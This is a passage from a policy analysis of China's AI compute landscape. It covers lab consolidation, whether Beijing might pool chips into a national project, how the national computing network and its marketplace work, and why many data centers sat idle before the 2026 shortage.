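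Companies from outside the AI industry are also developing language models. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, from autumn 2026, compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building their own models from scratch. The Chinese companies appear to be the game developer miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. Xiaomi and Meituan already had models by April (Fortune, 2026). Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, at the end of June. It was the largest model yet trained on Chinese chips, according to *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026).

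Xiaomi's reasons for building its own model suggest that such companies will be hard to discourage. Tech Buzz China reports that Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said in June that the company could not fully control how its devices work without a model of its own. Xiaomi plans to spend 60 billion yuan on AI over three years. A cheaper or better model from a national lab would not give it that control, because Xiaomi would still depend on an outside supplier.

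The field has narrowed, however. The exhibition at the 2025 conference in Shanghai featured more than 100 models. By July 2026 the number had fallen sharply, and Graylin and colleagues judged that consolidation was "well advanced", though regional champions remained. Several of the "AI Tigers", a nickname for China's best-known AI start-ups, had stopped developing their own foundation models by the end of 2025, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025). Those still developing models were selling shares to cover large losses. Zhipu lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 12 times its revenue of 191 million yuan.

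Both trends can be real, because small developers are leaving while large companies enter. A failed start-up with a few hundred chips frees up almost nothing for the others, whereas Meituan's 50,000 chips would be half of one of the large clusters that Harithas expects China to build. China can therefore have fewer developers while its compute stays just as divided.

Consolidation might still make a national project easier later. Eight companies are easier to merge or direct than a hundred, and the state already owns part of DeepSeek. But the companies that survive will also be richer and have more to lose from a national project.

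### What competition does for a country short of chips

The usual objection to a divided field is that labs waste scarce compute by repeating one another's experiments. Open-weight releases, in which a developer lets anyone download and modify its model, reduce this waste. Moonshot published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3, so its rivals can learn from its work without repeating the same experiments. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has to force companies to share what they know, but much of that sharing already happens voluntarily, so a merger would mainly add pooled chips.

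Scarcity also pushes each lab to get more out of its hardware. Moonshot reported a 250% gain in computing efficiency for Kimi K3. MiniMax released its M4 model on December 6, 2026, and its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model only 50 points out of 100 because limited compute had held it back. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) also reports Yan's figure of a 55-fold improvement in overall efficiency in two months. With several labs pursuing such gains separately, China doesn't have to rely on one team's ideas. A single project would have more chips for each experiment but might try fewer approaches.

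MiniMax's experience also supports the case for centralization. If its founder is right that compute was the biggest constraint, efficiency gains did not remove the shortage, and a lab with several times as many chips could have used the same methods to train a better model.

Chinese labs also owe some of their success to foreign models and chips. Lin reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used "distillation", training their own models on the outputs of American ones, to gain capability they had not paid to develop. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia hardware that they access through partners outside China. Beijing can't pool chips that belong to data centers in other countries, and the operators might refuse to serve an openly state-run project. Private companies have therefore had access to compute that a national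 project would probably lose.

That advantage may not last, because the American license requirement of November 2026 could cut off this access. Chinese labs would then depend more on chips inside China, where Beijing has much more power over who uses them.

### Spreading AI or racing to AGI

Many people who expect China's AI to stay divided also point to Beijing's goals for the technology. According to American Affairs, the State Council's "AI+" plan aims for 70% integration of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Factories, hospitals and government offices have different needs, so reaching those targets requires many suppliers who can adapt models to particular jobs, as well as low prices and a great deal of compute for inference. Competition produces many suppliers and pushes prices down, even when price wars ruin some of the companies.

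A single project makes more sense if the aim is to build AGI first. If the first country to succeed gains a decisive advantage, it may be worth putting most of the chips into one training run and making ordinary users wait. Yang and Zhang think the United States may keep its lead in such a race. But they argue that if most of AI's value comes from cheap, widespread use, the United States could build the best models and still lose the contest to reshape industry.

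American Affairs traces the preference for widespread use partly to Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese computer scientist and investor. Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* compared AI to electricity, whose benefits went largely to the people who found uses for it. Lee thought AGI was decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. American Affairs doesn't attribute this view to the Chinese government, and concludes that Beijing is supporting several approaches and has not yet settled on one.

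Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute points out in DigiChina's forum that China's Five-Year Plan includes exploring both AGI and ultra-large computing clusters. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, notes that the plan's wording on AGI is modest. It encourages the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI", and the government's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention the subject. Costigan takes this to mean that Beijing sees AGI as worth researching but doesn't want it to become China's only approach to AI.

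"Exploration" is much weaker than the "unconventional measures" promised for chips, so the passage is poor evidence of a crash program, though it does show that Beijing has some interest in AGI. The clusters are more ambiguous evidence, because the state could use them to train one very large model or rent them out to many customers. The same part of the plan supports compute leasing and lower costs for small companies, which suggests that renting is at least part of the purpose.

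A race to AGI does not require a single project, although the argument from goals also assumes that it does. American companies are racing toward AGI in competition with one another. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have said that AGI is their mission too, and neither waited for Beijing to make it a national priority. A government that wants AI used everywhere doesn't necessarily need ten frontier labs, either. It could pay one lab to build an excellent open model and let thousands of companies adapt it. Beijing's goals affect how much compute it will reserve for users, but they don't determine how many labs will share the rest.

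### Where the two sides disagree

People who expect concentration and people who expect continued competition could agree on most of the facts so far: chips are scarce, the state steers the companies, and weaker developers are dropping out. They disagree about how much China loses by having several frontier labs. If larger training runs matter most, each lab's small share of the compute will leave it further behind every year. If new methods matter more, and spread quickly through open releases, the division does less harm. The gap between the best Chinese and American models over the next few years will be useful evidence, though American controls on renting compute and on distillation will also affect it.

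People who expect a national project and people who don't also disagree about whether Beijing would take chips that a successful company is already using. Ordering Alibaba or ByteDance to hand over a large cluster would hurt a company that serves millions of users, and probably the city that depends on its taxes. People who expect a national project think Beijing would accept those losses if it were worried enough about falling behind.

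The last disagreement is about what Beijing would do if Xi became convinced that AGI was close. Those who expect concentration think Beijing would merge the labs. But it could also give three or four favored labs far more compute and have them race one another, much as the Five-Year Plan proposes for other critical technologies. China would then be pursuing AGI urgently and under close state direction, but still without a single national project.

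## What the national computing network pools and who directs it

Chinese officials often use language that fits Harithas's view of the national computing network as a pool of compute. In July 2026 Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that the first stage was to pool computing resources nationwide and that about 70% of this work was done. But according to China Daily, he meant that about 70% of China's computing resources were now listed in a single database, updated in real time, which doesn't change who owns the chips or what they run.

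### Eight hubs and the cables between them

The network grew out of East Data West Computing, which China launched in 2022, before the American controls. Most customers for computing are in the east, where data centers are expensive to build, while the west has land and energy. Planners therefore designated eight regions as national hubs. Four are centers of demand, around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, are inland regions with plentiful energy. The hubs contain ten "national clusters", and planners have since added three zones where they coordinate data centers with power supply.

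A national cluster is a planning zone, not a cluster of chips that can work on one job. Many owners put up separate buildings there, each with its own machines. The city of Langfang alone, an hour's drive from Beijing, has 36 data centers, which serve Huawei, JD.com and other companies, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026).

Wang and Wu (2026) report in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* that the eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI compute by the end of March 2026. This is less concentrated than it sounds because the hubs include the country's richest coastal regions. The figure doesn't show how much computing has moved west or who owns the chips.

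Cheap power strongly influences where companies build data centers. Inner Mongolia sells green electricity for about 0.35 yuan ($0.05) per kilowatt-hour and is cold enough to cool data centers with outside air for nearly ten months a year. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026 and had invested a combined total of more than 200 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

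Sending work inland requires fast cables. By the end of 2025 China had built 145 trunk cables around the hubs, and data could travel between any two hubs, or from any province to a hub, in under 20 milliseconds, according to China.com.cn's *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026), a report on an NDRC press conference. Chatbot users would not notice a delay that short.

The official blueprint, the NDRC's *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), calls for optical links of 400 or 800 gigabits a second between the hubs and the places that need computing. A 400-gigabit channel carries 50 gigabytes a second, so a customer with the whole channel could send a 10-terabyte dataset across the country in under four minutes. But a single Nvidia chip can exchange data with its neighbors 18 times as fast. The links are therefore well suited to sending a job to a distant data center, but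 using them to make two data centers work as one is much harder.

### How a job reaches a data center

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is building the system that matches jobs to chips. Its 2025 action plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common technical standards, an identifier for each computing resource, and national, regional and industry platforms. The ministry wants computing to be available to users on demand by 2028.

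The platforms are called interconnection nodes, with one national node above regional and industry nodes. An official construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes the systems each node needs. It lists functions but not the steps a customer takes, so the order below is partly an inference.

Suppose a small company in Shanghai wants 64 chips for a week to adapt an open model to its products.

1. Data center owners with chips to rent have already registered them at a node's service center. The node has given each resource a code that records its owner, location, type and specifications, and has connected to the owner's system through a standard interface.
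2. The company visits the service center online and describes what it needs.
3. The node's selection system searches the registered resources and recommends some, along with a route for the data. China Mobile's scheduling platform, which does a similar job within the company's own network, takes account of a task's urgency, its budget and the type of chip it needs.
4. The company rents the chips through the service center, which sends the job and the data to the data center.
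5. The data center runs the job and returns the result, while the node monitors the process.

The network moves data and computing tasks (People's Daily, 2026), while the chips stay where they are and their owners still manage them.

Officials mostly cite small jobs as examples. A hospital in Hubei uploads a CT scan and gets a preliminary assessment in under ten seconds. A satellite station in the same province processes its images at the AI computing center next door. Zhang Xianghong, who leads a working group on standards for the network, told Wang and Wu that remote surgery would go first, while film rendering and the training of large models could wait. He was talking about which jobs can tolerate delay rather than which matter most, but it would be odd to make training wait on a network built mainly to train a frontier model.

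### Who owns the chips and sets the price

More than 200 providers offer computing on the national marketplace. Some of the largest owners of data centers are state companies, such as the carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, but others are private. The MIIT plan covers "public" compute but doesn't define the term, which seems to mean capacity that owners offer to outside customers. If so, the plan excludes the chips that ByteDance keeps for training its own models, which are the kind that would be most useful to a national project.

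The plan doesn't set prices either. It describes the system as led by the market and promoted by the government, and calls for rules on how to measure, price and trade computing. These rules were still incomplete in September 2026, when the economist Zhu Keli told CCTV News that China needed better standards for pricing and measurement and fewer barriers between regions (*国常会最新部署算力网建设 企业将迎来哪些机遇？*, 2026).

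Measurement is an obstacle because different chips do different amounts of work in an hour. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 60% of the work of an H100, so if a data center rents it out for 70% of the H100's price, the customer pays about 17% more for the same work. Buyers can't easily compare offers until the marketplace has a unit that accounts for this difference, which makes a national market hard to run.

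The MIIT plan does not require owners to supply capacity. It relies mostly on encouragement, support and guidance. It also calls for rules on how resources leave the system, which would make little sense if owners had to stay.

The network is voluntary on paper, but that wouldn't protect an owner whose chips Beijing badly wanted. The state-owned carriers are less able to refuse than a private company, because the state can give them instructions without publishing a rule. Officials could also press private owners to join by making a connection to the network a condition for land or power, and Beijing's treatment of Alibaba shows that it can override a private company.

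### How much is monitored, connected and scheduled

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026) gives the precision as 16-bit, so the total is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s. This is plausible, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply a national total of around 2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025.

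News reports often give this total next to figures about the network, which makes it look like the network's capacity. It is really an estimate of all the AI compute in the country, whoever owns it. Much less of it has reached the later stages of integration:

| Stage | What it means for a chip | Extent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | It is part of the official national total | 2,185 EFLOPS in June |
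| Monitored | A state database tracks where it is and how busy it is | 1,370 EFLOPS, about 72% of the total at the time (Wang and Wu) |
| Connected | Outside users can reach it over fast lines, using common standards | More than 70 transmission channels and 17 approved regional nodes, with no total in EFLOPS |
| Offered | Its owner lists it for rent | More than 2,000 products on the marketplace |
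| Scheduled | A platform sends it jobs from other organizations | No national total |

Monitoring is the most advanced of these efforts, but the figures are inconsistent. Wang and Wu's 72% dates from June and comes from a test platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory. In September, *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (People's Daily Overseas Edition, 2026) put the share at more than 60%. If the monitored capacity had stayed at 1,370 EFLOPS while the total rose to 2,185, the share would have dropped to 63%, so companies may be installing chips faster than the state can register them. The figures may also differ because they come from different platforms. Also in September, the MIIT announced that it had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide, which presumably means that its system covers every region, not every chip.

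The marketplace is open, but the state is still connecting it to platforms in 31 provincial-level regions. It had more than 10,000 registered enterprise users by September, though some may never have rented anything. At a computing conference that month, officials released figures for users, products and monitoring records, but not for hours of computing sold. Chongqing alone aims to have more than 10,000 companies using computing power by 2027, according to Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026).

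Scheduling goes further than a marketplace, where a customer picks a data center from a list. A scheduling platform decides where each job runs and can move jobs between owners to keep all their chips busy. This is mostly still to come, according to Gao, who expects the network to begin coordinating jobs among selected participants over the next five years, at first within companies or between partners. Moving jobs freely among many providers, without users knowing where their work runs, could take one or two decades.

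Some operators already schedule jobs across their own sites. Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) describes a center in Zhengzhou with tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerators, which takes in work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Cao Zhiguang, a vice president at the Henan subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, says scheduling has raised utilization across its network from less than 50% to full load. Literal full load is unlikely, since some machines are always under repair, and Cao's company has an interest in the result. But if the center is nearly as busy as Cao says, scheduling works at a considerable scale when the participants have agreed to it.

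The NDRC was more cautious at its June press conference, where it said that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling still needed breakthroughs. In late November the MIIT, the NDRC and the cyberspace regulator issued a plan that calls for building a unified national platform for monitoring and scheduling, according to Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给* (2026). So the platform was still to be built nearly two years after the NDRC's guidelines called for it.

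An MIIT plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If this is also a 16-bit figure, China would have to add the equivalent of 7.7 million H100s in four and a half years. That requires growth of about 40% a year. At the pace of the year to June 2026, China would reach the target around the end of 2027. Planners may expect chip shortages to slow the build-out, or they may have chosen a target they were sure to meet. The target covers the whole country's compute, not a pool that the state would control.

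### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The strongest reason to think that the network could become more than a marketplace is a plan reported in June 2026. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, which relies on unnamed sources, says that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting the plan, which would spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centers over five years. The aim was to link the scattered sites into one network by 2028. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds.

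A plan like this would change who owns Chinese compute. Beijing has little direct control over chips that private companies bought for themselves, but it wouldn't need to seize chips in a data center that the state had paid for and a state carrier ran. The carriers are already building on a large scale. China Daily reports that China Mobile has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers, over three times the power of the fictional development zone in *AI 2027*. But these contracts cover power and buildings, not chips, and the capacity will be spread over many sites.

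The consultancy Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they released the NDRC's guidelines and projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. It also calls the sum "peanuts". The projected investment averages about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone.

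Trivium is probably right that the total was not new. But the January 2025 guidelines cover data infrastructure in general, including data catalogs, digital identities and exchanges for trading data, so the two sums may not fund the same things. The guidelines' sections on computing and funding also don't mention an 80% quota or a leading role for the carriers in running data centers. Trivium doesn't address these details, which matter more to central control than the total does.

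The comparison with American spending is also uneven, because it sets a Chinese state plan against private American investment, while Bloomberg's figure leaves out Alibaba, Tencent and other private Chinese firms. The comparison shows that the state plan alone would not close the gap with the United States, but not whether the plan would give the state a large share of *Chinese* compute, which 2 trillion yuan might well be enough to do.

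The plan was still in early discussions when Bloomberg reported it, and Beijing does not appear to have adopted it in that form. Several official announcements have followed:

- On July 31 the NDRC said that it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).
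- On September 11 the State Council, China's cabinet, discussed the network. It called for more monitoring and scheduling, better use of market mechanisms, and support for companies that integrate resources, according to Xinhua's *国常会：进一步完善算力基础设施*.
- The MIIT's September plan, the one with the 9,800 EFLOPS target, foresees 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030.
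- In October a national plan for digital development repeated the goal of building the network faster, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划：加快构建全国一体化算力网* (2026).

None of these announcements includes the 80% quota or puts the carriers in charge of most data centers. Beijing could still be applying parts of the plan without publishing them, as it often does with guidance on which chips to buy.

The NDRC expects 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks alone, while the MIIT expects slightly less for information infrastructure, a broader category. The ministries must be counting different things, so these totals don't show that the plan Bloomberg reported doubled from 2 trillion yuan between June and July. The 4 trillion may include investment by private companies while the 2 trillion does not, but the NDRC has not published a breakdown.

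The state-owned Bank of China and its partners also plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan to computing companies by 2030 and to support at least 100 major AI computing centers. Even if all 300 billion yuan went to 100 centers, each would get only about 3 billion, enough to buy about 13,000 H100s at the 2022 price, with nothing left for buildings or power. The plan would therefore fund many mid-sized data centers, each much smaller than a frontier cluster.

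### What "market forces" means here

Nine days after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the commission would "strengthen coordination and provide policy guidance", according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out a network that the state mostly pays for and runs.

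The statement probably overstates the market's role. The Party has promised the market a "decisive role" in allocating resources since 2013, but the state has continued to intervene heavily. "Enterprise investment" probably includes investment by state companies. According to a translator's note to the NDRC guidelines, "social capital", the official term for money from outside the government's budget, covers state-owned firms and state-run banks. If China Mobile borrowed from Bank of China to build a data center that planners asked for, officials could describe the project as market-led.

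But other evidence supports Li. Private companies have put over 200 billion yuan into Inner Mongolia, the marketplace has hundreds of sellers, and the MIIT plan leaves owners free to stay out. Local governments also make their own deals. Chongqing is bringing in computing power from Xinjiang under an agreement between the two regions, and its plan invites companies to invest in the Xinjiang sites on market terms. Chongqing expects to be able to schedule 100 EFLOPS by 2027, which is less than 5% of the national total in June 2026. It is building up its own platform to schedule this computing power.

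Nobody is fully in charge of the network. The NDRC leads on the hubs and investment, while the MIIT leads on the nodes and technical standards. Provinces run their own platforms, and the carriers own many of the cables and data centers. The planned unified platform might improve coordination. For now, a ministry that wanted 100,000 chips for one training run would have to negotiate with several other parts of the state before it reached the private companies.

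The network has clearly reached the first of the four degrees of central control, siting, and has partly reached the second, a marketplace. Owners choose whether to offer their chips and customers choose what to run, so it is not a system of allocation, and it is further still from a single project. One item in the MIIT plan does point toward frontier training, calling for software that can combine different makes of chip in clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 to train models with up to 10 trillion parameters. But the plan treats this as a technical goal for the industry and doesn't name an organization that would get to use such a cluster.

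The monitoring system would matter more than the marketplace if Beijing went further. To ration chips, a government has to know where they are, who owns them and how busy they are, and China has already collected much of this information. But the same database also helps a small company find 64 spare chips, so building it is not a sign that Beijing intends to ration. A rule that made owners reserve part of their capacity for jobs chosen by a ministry would be a better sign.

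## Idle data centers and what they show

In 2024 and 2025, Chinese technology companies could not buy enough AI chips, yet many of the country's new data centers had few customers. The companies wanted large numbers of fast chips with good links between them, but much of what local governments and speculators had built was floor space or small groups of slower chips.

### A building boom without customers

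China's data center boom began in 2022 with East Data West Computing. Builders announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024, according to TechSpot. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) describes a March 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review that found many of the new buildings empty.

Reuters found in procurement documents that state investment in these centers rose tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (summarized in w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*, 2025). A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had built on speculation, expecting government agencies and state companies to rent the capacity. Developers canceled 11 such projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to mid-2025.

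These sums are modest compared with what the big companies spend. According to China Securities Journal (2026), Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79.2 billion yuan, more than three times the state total for 2024. Reuters probably missed projects that local governments funded in other ways, but most of China's AI money did not go to the idle centers.

Local officials win promotion with visible results, and a data center provides those even if it has no customers. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) explains that their superiors judge them on investment, server racks and rated computing power. A company that rents out chips cares instead about the hours it can sell, the stability of the cluster and the cost of running a model. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026) points out that a finished data center can also help a local state investment company borrow from banks. Even counties joined in, including Dong'e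 in Shandong, which planned a 1.5-billion-yuan computing center.

### Why the customers stayed away

Many people blame distance for the idle data centers. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that data centers in remote western provinces never made economic sense, because customers had to accept worse performance and access in exchange for lower operating costs. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that in mid-2025 many western sites still missed the official target of a 20-millisecond delay. EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* also cites data centers being too far from AI companies to respond quickly.

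Distance can't be the main cause of idle data centers, because some remote sites are fully booked before they open. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus at Ulanqab planned for 800 megawatts, with all four phases built to order for two internet giants. Ulanqab has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing, but the bigger difference from the idle sites is probably that its developer had customers before it started building.

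The centers' size mattered more. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告(2025年)* (2025) by CAICT, a think tank under the MIIT, training a large general model takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, while a center with 0.1 EFLOPS can run finished models, adapt them to particular uses or train small ones. Small local centers are typically that size, which is equivalent to about 100 H100s at 16-bit precision.

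The ordinary data center industry had a similar problem. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, explain that the industry developed by serving many small tenants, while American developers were already building huge campuses for a few large ones. AI then changed who the customers were. ByteDance alone now occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity, and it rents nearly all of the space it uses. A company that large has little use for a half-empty building designed for small tenants.

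Weak operators made the problem worse. CAICT describes a habit of putting construction ahead of operation, and says centers led by local governments and state investment companies in particular need to improve. According to 心智观察所, a thousand chips with slow links and crude scheduling may do less useful work than 200 well-tuned ones. Some small local centers are well used. One in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, filled more than 80% of its capacity within three months of offering DeepSeek's models, and one in Ningbo has been over 80% used since it opened in 2023. CAICT chose both as success stories, so they are hardly typical.

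Many centers also had chips suited to the wrong work. In 2023 and 2024, their planners expected many companies to train their own models. After DeepSeek released a strong open model, most customers wanted to adapt or run an existing one. Running a model, called inference, depends more on a chip's memory and how fast it can move data than on calculating speed. Chinese chips had another disadvantage because most developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's software. A customer that moves its model to another make of chip may spend more on engineers than it saves on rent.

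Finally, the chip shortage leaves some data centers empty. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC's most advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. At one western computing park, a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips has less than 20% of its racks filled, either because it lacks customers or because the chips haven't arrived.

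### What the utilization figures count

"Utilization" can mean the share of racks with servers in them, the share of servers that are switched on, how heavily the chips are used, or how much of the capacity brings in money. Engineers also use the term for the calculations a chip does during training as a share of its theoretical maximum. CAICT considers 40% to 50% fairly good on that measure, so a cluster that trains a model day and night can still look half idle.

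| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80% unused | Chinese news outlets, cited by MIT Technology Review in March 2025 (AIwire) | Newly built computing resources |
| 20% to 30% in use | Reuters reporting, July 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | Load at some underused data centers |
| About 30% in use | Research institute of the server maker Inspur (赛格大道) | Average use of computing power at AI data centers nationwide |
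| 36.8% in use | CAICT, for 2025 (赛格大道) | Hours of AI chip time used, as a share of hours supplied |
| Under 50% of racks filled, under 30% of installed servers' capacity used | *Science and Technology Daily* (心智观察所) | One center in a western city, built for about 1,000 chips |

The last row shows how much the choice of measure matters. If half of a center's racks are full and those servers run at 30%, only 15% of its planned capacity is in use. A reporter could accurately describe that center as 50%, 30% or 15% utilized.

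The 80% figure has changed meaning the most. It originally referred to new computing resources, but a 2026 JPMorgan report mentioned an estimate that up to 80% of China's *data centers* might be idle. 心智观察所 objects that this groups AI centers with buildings for web hosting, cloud storage and scientific computing.

CAICT's 36.8% is the most precise figure, but it must leave out most of the country's chips, probably including those that big companies keep for themselves. It represents 1.4 billion hours of chip time used out of 3.8 billion supplied. That supply equals about 434,000 chips running all year, but Chinese buyers acquired more than 2.7 million accelerators in 2024 alone, according to market data that CAICT cites elsewhere.

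Another CAICT figure, the "cloud utilization rate," often causes confusion. In DigiChina's forum, Schaefer cites a rate of about 28% for China and 60% for the United States. The rate measures how widely organizations use cloud services instead of running their own computers, so a Chinese state company with its own data center would lower it even if none of the company's chips were idle.

### Beijing's clean-up

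The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers in early 2025. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after March 20 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the plans told Reuters that new projects would need a contract with a buyer and a minimum utilization rate, but gave no thresholds. The MIIT worked on a marketplace for the spare capacity. Its campaign to improve computing infrastructure that year was part of a policy that included reducing overcapacity, according to a translator's note in CSET's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025).

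In August 2025, a month after Xi complained that provinces were all choosing the same industries, the NDRC official Zhang Kailin promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI. Fortune linked the remarks to overcapacity in electric vehicles. The 15th Five-Year Plan then called for the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure". Schaefer reads this as Beijing reasserting its authority over where data centers go. The plan also encourages organizations to move to public clouds, whose operators can keep shared chips busier than scattered owners can.

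*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found that towns and counties were still competing for data centers in July 2026, despite the clean-up. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, is to get a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island. Builders also broke ground in July on a 5.1-billion-yuan center in Qingyang, Gansu, with room for 100,000 chips in its first phase. China had more than 500 AI data centers in use by June and nearly 400 more planned or under construction.

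These projects are much bigger than the ones the NDRC banned, and the ban may even have encouraged local governments to plan larger ones. Some may also already have buyers, as the developer at Ulanqab did. More building after 2025 therefore doesn't prove that local governments ignored the rules. However, 119 of China's 293 prefecture-level cities name AI in their own five-year plans, which suggests limited restraint.

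### The shortage of 2026

Demand for inference has since risen enormously. Chinese AI services processed about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day by March 2026, according to Xinhua. By December the figure was 175 trillion, according to CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026). One cause is the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Zhao (2026), in *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布*, reports that a single task once took a few dozen tokens and can now take tens or even hundreds of thousands.

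China's supply of AI compute also grew quickly. It reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). The research firm IDC and Inspur had forecast slightly less than that for the whole of 2026.

The idle capacity wasn't enough to hold prices down. The monthly rent for a server with H100 chips in the region around Beijing rose 48%, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that almost none of the chips in its cloud servers were idle. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3% in 2025, below its target, because for long periods it could not find chips to buy. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million by November.

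Some of this testimony comes from companies that profit from high prices. Xie Rendong, who says demand is growing three times as fast as supply, works for Tencent's financial cloud business, which sells computing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers on the world market. The surplus might eventually lower rental prices in China, but export controls keep Chinese companies from getting much of it.

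Good chips in well-run clusters no longer sit idle, but some of the remaining capacity still does. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports shortages of advanced capacity while some lower- and mid-tier capacity remains underused. Zheng Zheng, who helps run a computing services company in Shanghai, told a conference in November that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time". In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng adds that capacity runs short at peak hours and sits idle at others because prices don't vary with the time of day.

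It is hard to establish how idle the weaker centers are today. CAICT's count is for 2025, and Inspur's 30% has no clear date. H100 rents are little help because they reflect the value of the best available chips, not demand for older Chinese chips in Gansu. Demand for compute is strong enough that some of the weaker centers are probably getting more use now.

### How much compute Beijing could recover

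CAICT's count of 2.4 billion unused chip-hours in 2025 equals about 274,000 chips standing idle all year. A rough estimate from this count assumes that operators can realistically sell at most 80% of their hours, the level Ningbo reached, and that the average idle chip does a third of the work of an H100, which is about right for an A100.

| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| All unused chip time in the count | 274,000 chips |
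| Chip time that good management could fill | 187,000 chips |
| The same in H100 equivalents | 62,000 |
| The part in clusters of 10,000 chips or more, if that is 10% to 30% | 6,000 to 19,000 |

The share in the last row is a guess, but even generous assumptions give a small total. If each chip did half the work of an H100 and half of the chips were in large clusters, Beijing would recover the equivalent of 47,000 H100s, a little over half the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The count may also miss idle chips that their owners never offered for rent. Tripling the original estimate to allow for them gives the equivalent of 19,000 to 56,000 H100s, still less than Horinger and far less than the largest American sites.

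If the older recovered chips took over some inference, companies could move better chips to training. This would free at most about 62,000 H100 equivalents, assuming customers' software ran well on the older chips. China added about that much compute every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

Empty data center buildings are worth even less, because China already builds 100-megawatt data centers in under a year and AI servers don't fit easily into older ones. At Zhongwei in Ningxia, builders have raised the standard height of a server room from about 5 meters to 7.5, according to Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026). The new machines there need more than 200 times as many optical fibers as traditional servers.

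### A failure of coordination, or a reason to centralize?

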